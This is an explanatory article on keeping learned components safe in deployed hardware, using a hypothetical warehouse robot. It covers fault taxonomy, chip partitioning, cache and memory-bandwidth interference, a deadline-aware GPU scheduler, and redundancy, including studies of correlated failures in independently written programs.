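# Keeping machine-learning components within bounds in deployed hardware: partitioning, simulation, monitoring and visibility into the algorithm

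## What can go wrong when a learned component is built into a device?

A learned component is a part whose behaviour comes from a trained model rather than hand-written rules. Cars use learned components to find lanes and pedestrians in camera images, and medical devices use them to read scans. In an electric motor, a small neural network can replace a physical sensor by estimating the rotor's position from currents and voltages. These models run on chips inside machines that can hurt someone if the answer is wrong or late. Engineers have long had methods for making control electronics safe, but those methods start from a written description of what each part should do, and nobody has managed to write a complete one for recognising a person. Designers therefore assume that the learned component will sometimes be wrong, and try to limit the consequences.

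### A warehouse robot and its chip

A hypothetical warehouse robot carries shelves at 1.5 metres per second, about as fast as a brisk walk, in aisles where people also work. Similar machines exist. Many of Amazon's mobile robots stay inside restricted areas, but the company designed a newer one, Proteus, to move through spaces shared with people (IBTimes UK, *Amazon Has Deployed Over One Million Robots*, 2026).

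The robot's camera takes ten pictures a second, so the robot travels 15 cm between pictures. A neural network trained on labelled images processes each picture and outputs a position and a confidence score for every person it detects. A motor controller, written as ordinary code, brakes when a person is too close. *From Failure to Alignment* (2026) divides a car's system in almost the same way, with a learned pedestrian detector feeding a fixed-logic braking controller.

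All of this can run on one chip. *EdgeReasoning* (2025) describes Nvidia's Jetson AGX Orin, a common one for robots. Its 12-core CPU, the general-purpose processor, would run the control code. The network would run on the graphics processor (GPU), whose 2,048 small cores do arithmetic in parallel, or on one of two accelerators, circuits built only for neural networks. Small, fast memories close to the processors, called caches, hold recently used data from the 64 GB main memory, which the CPU and GPU share.

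Sharing memory can slow a program down even when nothing is broken. *Ripple* (2026) measured this on another Nvidia chip, the GB10. A CPU program's average wait for each item it fetched from memory rose from 126 to 284 nanoseconds while the GPU was streaming data from the same memory.

Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, write a machine of this kind as a loop:

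$$x_{t+1} = f(x_t,\; g(h(x_t, e)))$$

Here $x_t$ is the true state at time $t$, such as the robot's speed and its distance from the nearest person, and $e$ is the environment, including light, dust and fog. The function $h$ represents the camera and the network, which turn the true state into an estimate. The controller $g$ turns the estimate into a motor command, and $f$ is the physics that turns the command into the next state. Engineers can write down $f$ and $g$, but most problems arise in $h$.

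### Faults, errors and failures

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines failure, error and fault in the narrow senses that safety engineers use. A failure is the event in which a system's service departs from correct service. An error is a part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, and a fault is the cause, or supposed cause, of an error. For example, a flipped bit in one of the network's stored weights is a fault, which stays dormant until the network uses the weight. The wrong number that then spreads through the calculation is an error. If the robot drives into someone as a result, that is a failure. Many errors never cause a failure. Under this definition, a system can also fail while following its specification exactly, because the specification did not describe the job adequately.

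The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC, 2022) also distinguishes failures by origin in its overview of functional safety. Random hardware failures come from physical degradation, while systematic failures come from mistakes such as a wrong specification, a software bug or a faulty modification. A systematic fault is present in every robot of the same version, whereas a worn-out transistor affects only the robot it is in. By that test, faulty behavior in a trained model is systematic, since the whole fleet runs the same weights.

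### Four ways to hit a person

A hardware fault changes the calculation itself, and its effect depends heavily on where it occurs. In 16-bit floating-point format, flipping the lowest bit of a weight of 0.5 gives about 0.5005, and flipping the highest exponent bit gives 32,768. *Characterizing the Fault Response of the Intel Neural Compute Stick 2* (2026) reviews earlier simulations showing that one flip among the most significant bits of the weights can make a network's output nearly random. Other flips do very little. *Analysis of Single Event Induced Bit Faults in a Deep Neural Network* (2025) injected single-bit faults into a simulated accelerator and counted those that only shifted a number separately from those that changed the classification. For the robot, a drop in confidence from 0.93 to 0.91 is harmless, but failing to detect a person is not. The chip may raise no alarm in either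 case, which engineers call silent data corruption.

A model error can occur even when the hardware has no defect and executes the network exactly. Ty Garibay, then vice president of engineering at the chip company Mythic, says in Semiconductor Engineering's *Putting Limits On What AI Systems Can Do* that a network can be "incorrect correctly". If training has left it classifying a certain cat as a dog, it will do so every time, and testing the processor will not reveal the error. Miao and colleagues show the same thing in simulated cruise control, where a widely used detector missed a vehicle ahead in bad weather. They collected 45 scenarios in which the car violated its safety requirement when it relied on learned perception. The scenarios were selected because they went wrong, so the number is not a failure rate. *From Failure to Alignment* lists a pedestrian's size and clothing, the lighting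 and the weather as conditions that can cause a detector to fail. Most of these have equivalents in a warehouse, such as a crouching worker, a dark jacket or a dim aisle.

A learned component can also give a correct answer too late. In *Architectural Isolation as a Timing Safety Primitive for Edge AI Medical Devices*, Swami (2026) ran a small image classifier separately on the CPU and GPU of a Jetson Orin Nano, with a deadline of 100 ms per image. The idle CPU took 14.5 ms on average. When Swami loaded the chip with other computation, memory use, Bluetooth traffic and disk writes, the CPU's average rose to 104 ms and its 99th percentile to 165 ms. Its outputs did not change in any of the 30,000 runs, so a test of accuracy alone would have missed the slowdown. The GPU's average stayed at 10.6 ms throughout. The two versions also used different software and numerical precision, which makes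 the comparison between them less clean but does not affect the finding that the CPU slowed under load.

At 165 ms, the warehouse robot travels 25 cm before its controller receives the signal that a person is there, compared with 2 cm on the idle chip. The average time of 104 ms is arguably a bigger problem than the slowest cases, because a new picture arrives every 100 ms. A program that processes every picture falls 4 ms further behind each time. After a minute, the robot is braking in response to a picture taken 2.4 seconds earlier, when it was 3.6 metres further back. Larger models can make delays worse. Grover, Ranjan and colleagues (2026) explain in *Embodied Foundation Models at the Edge* that models which turn camera images and spoken commands into robot actions fetch their huge tables of weights again for every piece of output. This traffic competes with incoming sensor data for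 the shared memory and can cause delays long enough to miss control deadlines.

The remaining failure involves a second device. Suppose the warehouse buys another make of robot, whose depth sensor fills the aisle with infrared light that the first robot's camera can detect. Both robots passed their own tests, but $e$ in the loop above now includes infrared light, which nobody listed. The method of Miao and colleagues, like most others, relies on experts to name the environmental factors that matter. Semiconductor Engineering's *Why AI Systems Are So Hard To Predict*, an opinion piece that offers no measurements, argues that uncertainty compounds when such systems interact, because each one's roughly correct output becomes the next one's input.

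The evidence on problems within a single vehicle is firmer, though still qualitative. For *Requirements Debt in AI-Enabled Perception Systems Development*, Saeeda and Abraham (2026) interviewed 16 people from 13 automotive companies and three research institutes. They found that models combining data from several sensors need recalibrating whenever one sensor's specification changes. If a team skips or postpones recalibration, the data no longer match the logic that combines them.

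### Why testing the chip does not settle it

Chip designers are very good at verification, which means showing that a circuit does what its specification requires. The arithmetic units in an accelerator are easy to verify. An 8-bit multiplier has 65,536 possible pairs of inputs, and an engineer can check them all. Larger units have far too many possible inputs to check individually, but verification tools can work from the rules of arithmetic, which give the right answer for each one. Raik Brinkmann, then chief executive of the verification company OneSpin, told Semiconductor Engineering that the processing elements are small and easy to verify, and that the real problem begins with the software that runs on them.

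The person detector has no such rule. Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017), in *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, found that the main safety standard for car electronics assumes fully specified components. They asked what the specification for recognising a pedestrian would be. People and the network both learn such categories partly from examples, but a training set is a poor substitute for a specification. It covers only some of the inputs the device will meet, and it may contain few of the dangerous ones because those are rare. Checking the trained model against its training data proves little, since the model has already been fitted to that data.

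Salay and colleagues still see some use for specification here. Engineers can state the high-level requirement (identify pedestrians) and say in detail what data the training set must contain. They can also write partial rules. For example, if no pedestrian is over nine feet tall, a filter can throw out any "pedestrian" that is. This removes some false alarms but can't detect a person the network missed.

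The gap remains nine years later. In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) start from the premise that nobody can completely specify or analyse these systems at the level of the model. They add that a model's strong benchmark score does not establish that the machine around it behaves safely, and that a mathematical proof about a network helps only if someone has connected the proved property to what the whole system must do. They propose shifting the assurance effort from the model to the system. This seems right for the robot, because "find every person" is hard to define, while engineers can state and measure the requirement "do not touch a person while moving".

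Specifications were a weak point in control systems before neural networks were used. The IEC overview cites a British study of 34 control-system incidents, mostly in chemical plants and machinery. The study traced 44% of them primarily to the specification and only 15% to errors in design and implementation, though the sample is small.

Three more terms describe what designers can specify for the robot as a whole. A safe state is a condition in which the device poses an acceptably low risk. The robot's safe state is standing still, which makes it an easier case than a drone in flight. The operating domain is the set of conditions for which engineers designed and tested the device, such as a flat indoor floor, normal lighting and speeds up to 1.5 m/s. An integrity level grades how dependable a safety function has to be, and it applies to the function ("stop before reaching a person"), not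 to the chip. The IEC's scale runs from SIL 1 to SIL 4. A SIL 1 function reduces a risk by a factor of 10 to 100, and each further level multiplies that range by ten. If a machine would otherwise kill someone about once in 10 years, a SIL 1 function with a factor of 80 reduces that to about once in 800 years. Car makers use a different scale, from ASIL A to ASIL D, with D for the highest risk.

### Four groups of strategies

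In an April 2021 article for the chip-industry publication Semiconductor Engineering, Ed Sperling sorted the industry's methods for containing AI into four groups. The list is now dated, but the grouping is still useful.

| Sperling's group | In the warehouse robot | What it should catch |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Limited functionality | Detection and braking run on separate processors, and critical functions run more than once | Hardware faults, late answers |
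| Better simulation | Virtual robots meet virtual people, bad light and other machines before any sale | Model errors, unforeseen interactions |
| Real-time monitoring | Circuits and software check the chip, the sensors and the timing as the robot drives | Hardware faults, late answers, failing sensors |
| More visibility into algorithms | Engineers trace which parts of a picture led to a detection | The causes of model errors |

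The right-hand column gives aims, and the match is only approximate. Running the same network twice exposes a flipped bit, but an error in the model will occur in both runs. Simulation can reveal an interaction with another device only if someone has included that device in the simulator. Sperling described the work on visibility as still in progress, and it serves mainly to explain mistakes after they happen. In the article, Brinkmann proposed a second system that acts as a safety control on the AI, built around a list of the bad situations it has to catch. This proposal does not have its own group among the four, although it is most directly relevant to the risk of failing to detect a person, because such a system can stop the robot without a full definition of what a person looks like.

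The article's treatment of adaptation is also dated. Most deployed models do not retrain themselves in use, and Brinkmann said in the same article that retraining happens "in the factory, and not at the edge". Yet the article discusses at length concerns about how AI systems will behave after they adapt, and the companion piece on prediction describes them as "built to adapt and self-optimize". A reader could easily conclude that a warehouse robot changes its own model as it works.

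A trained network is usually altered before it runs on a device. *Ensuring Trustworthiness of AI-Enhanced Embedded Systems* (Scholz, Schäfer and colleagues, 2025) describes the process for a motor controller from the chipmaker Infineon. Engineers train the network, convert its weights to a less precise number format, simplify it and compile it into code for the chip. The controller therefore runs a fixed copy whose outputs differ slightly from those of the network they trained. In this case the differences were small, with more than 95% below 0.005 against a tolerance of 0.017.

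When a deployed model seems to have adapted, there are usually two possible explanations. The first is that its surroundings may have changed. If a warehouse installs new lamps or issues new jackets, a robot's error rate can change even though its weights stay the same, which is one form of drift. The second is that somebody may have installed a new version of the model. Saeeda and Abraham's interviewees described retraining and software updates that change what the same hardware does, while the written requirements still describe the old behaviour. For that reason, Scholz and colleagues want every model update to trigger a review of the safety assumptions, including those the previous version satisfied.

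## How does partitioning keep one part of a chip from disturbing another?

In the warehouse robot, the person detector and the motor controller run on the same chip, so a crash in the detector's software could in principle disable the brakes. Robot makers used to avoid this by running the functions on separate computers. *Jiao* (Yen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual arrangement as small microcontrollers for the motors and a separate Linux computer for perception. Each extra sensor or accelerator adds cost, wiring and possible points of failure to such a design, so designers have been moving everything onto one shared chip. Partitioning is meant to restore the separation by dividing that chip so that functions cannot corrupt or delay one another.

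Designers want freedom from interference, which means that a failure in one element cannot cause a failure in a more critical one. It also saves a lot of work. Benz, Ottaviano and colleagues (2025) explain in *AXI-REALM* that all the safety functions on a shared chip take the highest integrity level among them unless the designer can show that they are independent. Without that evidence, the robot's maker would have to develop the detector and the Linux system underneath it as rigorously as the brakes.

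Programs must be isolated from each other in both space and time. Isolation in space means that one program cannot change data another uses. Isolation in time means that one program cannot make another fail by blocking or using up a resource they share.

### Isolation in space

Suppose a bug makes the detector's software write part of a picture to the memory that holds the motor controller's speed limit. What happens next depends on which part of the system does the writing.

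If the detector is an ordinary program on the CPU, the memory management unit (MMU) blocks its stray write. Programs use virtual addresses, which the MMU translates into physical addresses by looking them up in a table. The operating system fills in that table with the blocks of memory, called pages, that the program may use. The motor controller's pages are not in the detector's table, so the stray write has no valid translation. The MMU raises a fault, the operating system ends the detector, and the speed limit does not change.

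That protection fails if the bug is in Linux itself, or in a camera driver running inside it, because Linux controls the tables. A hypervisor, a small layer of software beneath the operating systems, handles this case by splitting the computer into virtual machines, each with its own operating system. It keeps a second set of tables that translate each system's "physical" addresses into real ones, and the operating systems cannot edit them. Linux can then crash completely while the motor controller keeps running in another virtual machine, on CPU cores reserved for it.

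Yen and colleagues used a hypervisor called Jailhouse, which fixes the division of cores, memory and devices when it starts, so it makes no decisions about sharing them while the robot is moving. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), which reports controlling a pendulum from two such partitions, describes hypervisors that run directly on the hardware as the emerging standard for separating neural networks from trusted code. One attraction is their small size, which leaves less code to attack.

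The GPU is harder to contain because, like neural-network accelerators and camera interfaces, it can read and write memory without going through the CPU. This is called direct memory access (DMA). Cunha, Martins and colleagues (2026) point out in *System-Level Isolation for Mixed-Criticality RISC-V SoCs* that a program barred from a region of memory can have a DMA device write there instead. A program can also do this by accident if it gives the device a wrong address. The usual safeguard is an input-output memory management unit (IOMMU), which Arm calls an SMMU. It translates and checks the addresses that devices use. According to Cunha and colleagues, real chips tend to use one for only some of their devices.

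Firewalls on the on-chip network, the wiring that connects processors, memory and peripherals, can also keep one part of a chip from disturbing another. Each request carries an identifier for the unit that sent it. A checker in front of the memory or peripheral compares the identifier with a list of permissions. If the GPU has no permission to write to the motor-control registers, the checker blocks the request, whatever address the software used.

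A firewall can distinguish only between units that have different identifiers. Cunha and colleagues report that the Cortex-A53 cores in a cluster on NXP's S32G processors share one identifier, so a firewall cannot allow access by one core and block another. One family of Renesas chips sets permissions for groups of units, so a less critical unit can inherit access meant for a more critical one. In some Arm-based designs, privileged software can rewrite the firewall's rules while the device is running, so a fault in that software can remove the protection. Designers have to check these details for each chip because vendors have implemented them very differently.

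Even if every barrier holds, the crashed detector has stopped sending detections, so the motor controller is running without information about where people are. A watchdog is a timer that triggers a response to such a failure unless a regular signal, or heartbeat, arrives in time. Yen and colleagues put theirs in a third partition that directly controls the brakes and the circuits that enable the motors. If heartbeats stop, this partition can halt the robot whatever the main controller commands, and an operator has to acknowledge the stop before the robot moves again.

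### Isolation in time

Processor time is the easiest resource to reserve. The designer can give the motor controller its own core, or fixed time slots on a shared one. Yen and colleagues measured the effect of partitioning on an industrial robot arm whose controller runs 1,000 cycles a second. With perception software on the same unpartitioned chip, 1% of cycles were more than 69 microseconds longer or shorter than normal, and the worst was off by 321.5 microseconds. Partitioning reduced those figures to 7.8 and 32.8 microseconds. Neither set-up missed a cycle, so the benefit was steadier motion. The test covered only one type of workload.

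A reserved core still shares other hardware with its neighbours, such as the shared cache. If the detector fills this cache with image data, it pushes out the motor controller's data, which the controller then has to fetch again from slower main memory. Designers can prevent this by dividing the cache, which works like a grid. An item's address determines its row, but it can go in any column of that row. Way partitioning reserves columns for each program or core and needs hardware support. Cache colouring reserves rows, which software can do by choosing which pages of memory each program receives.

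Main memory can deliver only a limited amount of data per second, called its bandwidth. Bandwidth reservation gives each core a budget of memory accesses for each short period and holds the core back until the next period once it has used them up. This requires counting the accesses, which is a problem on some recent AI hardware.

### NVIDIA's IGX Thor

NVIDIA's IGX Thor, a computer module for industrial robots and medical devices, combines most of these mechanisms. NVIDIA says the main part of the chip has 14 CPU cores and a GPU, which share 128 GB of memory with a bandwidth of 273 GB per second. It also lists SMMUs for the CPU complex and the GPU, firewalls on the on-chip network, a watchdog for work running on the GPU, and monitors for clocks, voltage and temperature.

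The chip also has a safety island, a small set of processors for safety functions. The island has its own power supply, clocks, inputs and outputs, and, according to NVIDIA's June 2026 product brief, its own memory. Each of these removes a way for a fault in the main computer to disable the island. For instance, a voltage drop caused by the GPU should not reset the island, and a stuck main clock should not freeze it. Separate inputs and outputs let it read an emergency-stop button or send a stop signal without relying on the main processors. In NVIDIA's forklift example, the logic that sends stop signals runs on the island. NVIDIA also lists configurations with a separate safety microcontroller outside the chip, which would still work if the whole chip failed.

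Customers can run only Linux on the main CPU, or add a hypervisor with two virtual machines. One virtual machine runs Linux for the AI software, and the other runs QNX, an operating system designed for predictable timing, for safety-critical functions. The warehouse robot could run its detector under Linux and on the GPU, its motor controller under QNX, and a heartbeat monitor on the island. These boundaries would not be equally strong. QNX's *Simplifying Safety in Robotics* notes that software separates the QNX and AI partitions, whereas the island is separate in hardware.

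The safety ratings differ too. For handling random hardware failures, NVIDIA's brief rates the chip as a whole at up to SIL 2 and the island at SIL 3. It says the development process, which is meant to prevent systematic failures, is compatible with SIL 3. None of these ratings covers a customer's neural network. In June 2026, GamesBeat's *Nvidia unveils Halos for Robotics to improve robot AI compute and safety* reported that the inspection company TÜV Rheinland was still assessing whether IGX Thor was ready for certification. NVIDIA's *Robotics Safety* page tells readers to check the current documents for the exact configuration and scope.

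### Where isolation leaks

In *Arm DynamIQ Shared Unit and Real-Time*, Pradhan, Ottaviano and colleagues (2025) tested whether dividing a cache always helps the program that gets a protected share. They used three commercial chips with a DynamIQ Shared Unit, which connects a cluster of Arm cores and contains their shared level-3 cache. The unit can divide this cache by columns into four parts. The researchers ran computer-vision programs on one core while a second core ran a program written to put extreme pressure on memory, so their results are closer to a worst case than to typical warehouse operation.

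Partitioning often worked on two chips from Rockchip. In one test on the RK3568, a competing program slowed an object-tracking program by a factor of up to 1.28, and splitting the cache equally reduced this to 1.08. On Orin, a depth-estimation program ran more slowly with a quarter or half of the cache reserved for it than with no partitioning. The researchers attribute the weak protection to Orin's additional level-4 cache, which all the clusters share and the partitioning does not cover. The program probably no longer fitted in its smaller share of level 3 and had to use level 4 more often, where the competing program could still push its data out.

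The smaller Arm cores in the Rockchip chips detect long runs of consecutive writes and send them straight to memory, bypassing the cache. The cache then needs little protection from these writes, so partitioning only leaves the vision program with less cache space. Under this interference, the tracking program's worst slowdown on the RK3568 rose from 1.59 without partitioning to 2.8 when it had a quarter of the cache. In a related test with the bypass disabled, partitioning became effective again.

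Competition for memory bandwidth is a more serious source of interference between partitions for a robot that runs large models. In Swami's medical-device experiment, the GPU kept its speed while the CPU was under load, but that shows only that CPU work did not disturb the GPU. GPU work can severely disturb the CPU.

*Ripple*, the November 2026 study that measured longer memory waits on NVIDIA's GB10 chip, tested the DGX Spark, a small computer built around that chip. Four CPU tasks, including obstacle mapping and estimating distance from two cameras, took 1.7 to 2.5 times as long while a language model was generating text on the GPU. The same test produced no slowdown on a server whose GPU had its own memory.

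The cause is the amount of data the model reads. An 8-billion-parameter model reads about 15 GB from memory for each token (piece of text) it generates, while none of the robotic tasks moves more than 1.6 GB per run. The GPU also keeps thousands of memory requests waiting at once, and the CPU's few requests have to compete with them. A partition that protects the CPU task's cores and data does not prevent this competition.

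Conventional bandwidth reservation was not available on the DGX Spark because its firmware exposed no counters for memory bandwidth and no way to limit each processor's share. The researchers tried giving the language model fewer of the blocks into which NVIDIA groups GPU cores, but going from 48 blocks to 8 barely reduced the CPU slowdown. One reason, according to *Towards Efficient and Practical GPU Multitasking in the Era of LLM* (2025), is that as few as 20% of a GPU's blocks can use up all the memory bandwidth. The paper adds that even NVIDIA's feature for physically dividing a GPU does not control bandwidth accurately.

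IGX Thor has the same amount of shared memory and the same memory bandwidth as the DGX Spark. Nobody in these studies measured Thor, and its controls may differ, but a designer should test a motor controller in the QNX partition while the GPU runs its largest model. The safety island has its own memory, so it should be less exposed to interference.

The IOMMU, though added for protection, can also cause delays. It keeps recently used address translations in a small cache, and devices that share it can push out each other's entries. Costa, Martins and Pinto (2025), in *Beyond the Bermuda Triangle of Contention*, measured the effect on an AMD Xilinx chip by having one device make 16-byte transfers while others competed for the same IOMMU. The average transfer time rose from about 185 to 272 nanoseconds, and in the worst case at a higher clock speed, a transfer took 1.79 times as long. With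 the IOMMU switched off, the same competition added only about 5% on average.

This delay would matter little for most robots. It was about 100 nanoseconds per transfer regardless of size, so it hardly affected 4 KB transfers. A controller that makes 20 small transfers in each 1 ms cycle would lose 2 microseconds, or 0.2% of the cycle. The delay matters more for devices that make many tiny transfers under very tight deadlines.

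### A 30 ms task with a 45 ms deadline

Suppose the warehouse robot updates its map of nearby obstacles ten times a second. The update takes 30 ms when the GPU is otherwise idle and has a deadline of 45 ms, so it can tolerate a slowdown of at most 1.5 times. The robot then starts running a language model on the same chip to understand spoken instructions.

With a 2.5-fold slowdown, the update takes 75 ms and misses its deadline by 30 ms. It still finishes before the next one starts, so no backlog builds up, but every map is late. Even the smallest slowdown in the *Ripple* measurements, 1.7-fold, would make the update miss its deadline.

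The *Ripple* researchers built a scheduler, also called Ripple, that turns the spare time before a deadline into a budget for GPU memory traffic. It models the task's completion time as

$$T = a + \kappa C$$

where $a$ is the time the task needs without interference, $C$ is the amount of data the GPU moves in the meantime, and $\kappa$ is the delay per gigabyte. The scheduler does not need a bandwidth counter. It calculates $C$ from the structure of the language model and estimates $\kappa$ from how long earlier runs of the task took.

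If the GPU moves 15 GB during the 75 ms update, it adds 45 ms of delay, so $\kappa$ is 3 ms per gigabyte. The task has 15 ms to spare, so the GPU may move at most 5 GB while the task runs. One token requires about three times that, so Ripple divides the model's work into layers, which in this model read about 0.39 GB each, and lets 12 of them run before pausing.

| Situation | Update finishes after | 45 ms deadline | Robot travels meanwhile |
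| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPU idle | 30 ms | Met | 4.5 cm |
| 1.7-fold slowdown | 51 ms | Missed | 7.7 cm |
| 2.5-fold slowdown | 75 ms | Missed | 11.3 cm |
| GPU limited to 5 GB | 45 ms | Just met | 6.8 cm |

Once the update finishes, the GPU can run freely until the next one. In this idealised case it moves 16 GB every 100 ms instead of 20 GB, so the language model keeps about 80% of its speed. The real scheduler also reserves a safety margin, because the delay varies from run to run.

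### What the remedies cost

Ripple kept late results within its 2% limit for every CPU task, in all four workload mixes and at every deadline setting tested. With most of the alternatives, the worst-affected task missed nearly all its deadlines. Pausing the language model whenever a CPU task was running still left 84.8% of one task's results late, because the pause took effect only after the model finished its current pass. At the more generous deadlines, about 5% of the GPU's potential working time went unused.

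The scheduler also occupies one of the chip's ten fast CPU cores and needs modified software to run the models. Its 2% limit on late results is a target rather than a guarantee. For an update that runs ten times a second, 2% would mean one late result every five seconds on average. That may be acceptable for an obstacle map if something else can still stop the robot, but a designer would not want to rely on it for final braking.

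Cache colouring takes cache away from programs even when nothing is competing for it. Costa, Moreira and colleagues (2025), in *SP-IMPact*, found that an image-processing program running alone took 1.45 times as long when limited to two of the cache's eight colours. Under heavy interference, giving it four colours reduced its slowdown from 2.25 times to 1.80 times. The gain was useful, but most of the interference remained because the programs still shared the path to memory. Colouring barely affected programs that made little use of memory.

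On chips whose clusters of cores have separate level-3 caches, one cluster can be reserved for critical work. Pradhan and colleagues found that interference on Orin was minimal when the competing program ran in a different cluster. Reserving a cluster needs no special scheduler, though it can leave expensive cores idle.

Benz and colleagues regulate bandwidth in hardware, using a circuit between each processor or device and the on-chip network. The circuit enforces a data budget for each period and splits long transfers into short pieces, so that a brief request from a critical program does not have to wait for a long transfer to finish. In an open-source research chip, splitting transfers cut the critical program's longest memory wait from 266 clock cycles to 11 and let it reach 68% of the speed it had when running alone. Giving it a larger share of the bandwidth raised this to over 95%,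 but left less for the other programs. The circuits added less than 2% to the chip's area, but a robot maker cannot add them to a chip it has already bought.

Designers can also keep clashing programs from running at the same time. Aviation guidance calls for identifying interference channels, the hardware resources through which one program can change another's behaviour or timing. In *Interferences within a certifiable design methodology for high-performance multi-core platforms*, Khelassi, Suchert and colleagues (2026) propose measuring how much the programs in each pair slow each other down, then having Linux freeze one while the other runs. This gives up some of the parallel computing that multi-core chips are bought for. On a Raspberry Pi 4, they flagged even the cores' private caches, because when the shared cache discards an item, the private copy must be discarded too.

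### A wrong answer still gets through

The detector has to send its results to the motor controller, so designers must leave at least one channel between the partitions. A hypervisor controls which memory the two sides share but does not check what they write to it. Yen and colleagues warn that a corrupted output from a neural network can pass through this channel and drive the motors outside their safe range.

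The researchers add three checks to each message. A checksum reveals data that changed in transit, a sequence number reveals lost or repeated messages, and a timestamp reveals old ones. The partition that controls the brakes also compares commands with fixed limits. They measured only the system's timing, so how many faults these checks catch in practice remains untested.

If the detector misses a crouching worker and reports an empty aisle, the report passes all of these checks because it arrives intact and on time, and "no person" is an ordinary value. The motor controller, protected by its own partition, then keeps the robot moving at 1.5 metres per second.

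## When does running several copies or several models help?

Redundancy means performing a function more than once and comparing the results. The warehouse robot could run identical copies of its person detector, or it could use different networks or sensors. That choice determines which problems a comparison can reveal.

### Lockstep, comparison and voting

In lockstep, the tightest form of duplication, two identical processor cores execute the same program and a small circuit compares their outputs at every clock cycle. One core often runs a cycle or two behind the other, so a dip in the supply voltage hits them at different points in the program and is less likely to corrupt both in the same way. Lockstep needs a second copy of everything it protects, so designers mostly use it for small safety processors.

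In duplication with comparison, two units do the same job on their own schedules, and a checker compares the finished results. Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986) describes how the Airbus A310 used two different programs on separate microprocessors to control the wing's slats and flaps. If their outputs differed by more than a set threshold, the system disconnected after a short delay, and the crew could still land using backup procedures.

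A disagreement between two units doesn't show which one is wrong, but that is acceptable if the device can quickly reach a safe state. Swedish State Railways used paired programs to control signals around Gothenburg, and the signals turned red when the programs disagreed. Similarly, the warehouse robot can stop when its units disagree.

An aircraft must keep working in flight, so its designers add a third channel and follow any two that agree. *Design and Analysis of a Fault Tolerant Computer for Aircraft Control* describes SIFT, a computer that ran each task on three separate processors and voted on every result. It could tolerate the failure of any one processor or data connection, then reconfigure itself to tolerate another. Yeh (1998), in *Design considerations in Boeing 777 fly-by-wire computers*, reports that the 777's flight controls have triple redundancy in electrical power, hydraulic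 power and communication paths as well as computing.

Suppose each of three channels fails with probability $p$, independently of the others. The vote fails if exactly two channels fail, which can happen in three ways, or if all three do:

$$P = 3p^2(1-p) + p^3 = 3p^2 - 2p^3$$

For $p = 0.01$ this gives 0.000298, so voting makes failure roughly 34 times less likely, assuming the voter itself never fails.

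### Failures that hit every channel

Real channels are rarely fully independent. In a common-cause failure, several channels fail together for one reason. Knight and Leveson mention an aircraft that crashed because a single vibration affected all three parts of a triply redundant system. In the robot, three processors might share a power supply, or load the network's weights from the same memory, where a flipped bit would affect all three.

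Suppose a tenth of each channel's failures have a cause that strikes all three channels. The shared part has a probability of 0.001, and the independent part of each channel has a probability of 0.009:

$$P \approx 0.001 + 3(0.009)^2 - 2(0.009)^3 \approx 0.0012$$

The gain has fallen from 34-fold to about 8-fold, and the shared cause now accounts for four-fifths of the remaining failures. Adding two more channels and taking a majority vote among all five would raise the gain only to just under 10-fold, and no number of channels could raise it above 10-fold. The designer would do better to give each processor its own power supply and its own copy of the weights.

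Identical copies of a network share every model error, so voting among them helps only against hardware faults. Redundant channels can catch a model error only if they differ in their networks, training or sensors, and the gain depends on how often they still fail together.

### Knight and Leveson's experiment

Software engineers faced this problem long before they used neural networks. In N-version programming, separate teams write several programs from one specification, and the device follows the majority. Supporters assumed that the programs would fail independently. Some argued that each program could then be less reliable than a program running alone would need to be, and one suggestion was to buy the programs by mail order from hobbyists.

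Knight and Leveson tested the assumption with 27 programs written by students at two American universities. Each program read simulated radar data and decided whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. A program had to pass 200 random tests to enter the experiment. The researchers then ran all 27 on a million more tests and compared their outputs with those of a heavily tested reference program.

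Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed on fewer than 1% of the tests. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, while about 126 such tests would be expected from their individual failure rates if they failed independently. On two of the tests, eight programs failed.

Many of the shared mistakes concerned geometry. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which can give a different answer in borderline cases because computers round numbers. Others forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle they form is 180 degrees as well as when it is zero. Programs from both universities shared these errors, and Knight and Leveson did not think the specification had caused them.

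The experiment covered one small problem, and most of the programmers had little professional experience, so the tenfold excess may not apply elsewhere. Some supporters of N-version programming disputed the work, and the researchers answered them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. They had originally concluded only that N-version systems may be less reliable than the theory predicts, not that such systems never work.

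One explanation they suggested is that some parts of a problem are harder than others. The same reasoning applies to pictures. Suppose 2% of the robot's pictures of people are hard because the aisle is dim or the person is crouching. Three different detectors each miss the person in half of the hard pictures, independently of one another, and never miss anyone in the rest, so each misses 1% of people overall. With $p = 0.5$, the voting formula also gives 0.5, so the majority misses half of the hard pictures, or 1% overall. Voting is therefore no better than using one detector, even though the detectors have no defect in common. If each detector missed more than half of the hard pictures, voting would be worse than using one.

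### Can independence be tested?

A safety case would need much less testing if redundant subsystems failed independently. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017), which sets out the approach of the driving-technology company Mobileye, estimates that testing a complete car statistically would take more than a billion hours of driving, about what 3.3 million cars record in a year. If three subsystems failed independently, each could make a dangerous error about once in 55,000 hours, and the majority would still be wrong only about once in a billion hours. The paper relies on a weaker condition, approximate independence.

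Even the weaker condition is hard to demonstrate. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that experiments cannot justify assuming independence at the low failure rates that life-critical systems require. At those rates, joint failures are so rare that a realistic test may never produce one. The 55,000-hour figure therefore depends on an assumption that is about as hard to test as the complete car.

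Two studies from 2026 tested whether AI-written programs fail independently. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the missile experiment with 48 programs produced by different combinations of AI models, coding tools and programming languages. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of a million tests, compared with the 115 expected if failures were independent. Many programs shared the same geometrical error, which appeared in all three languages.

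Voting still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three. But one program, with 10,469 failures, accounts for more than half of the single-program average, and 27 of the 48 programs never failed. Much of the gain came from outvoting that one program, which better testing might have rejected.

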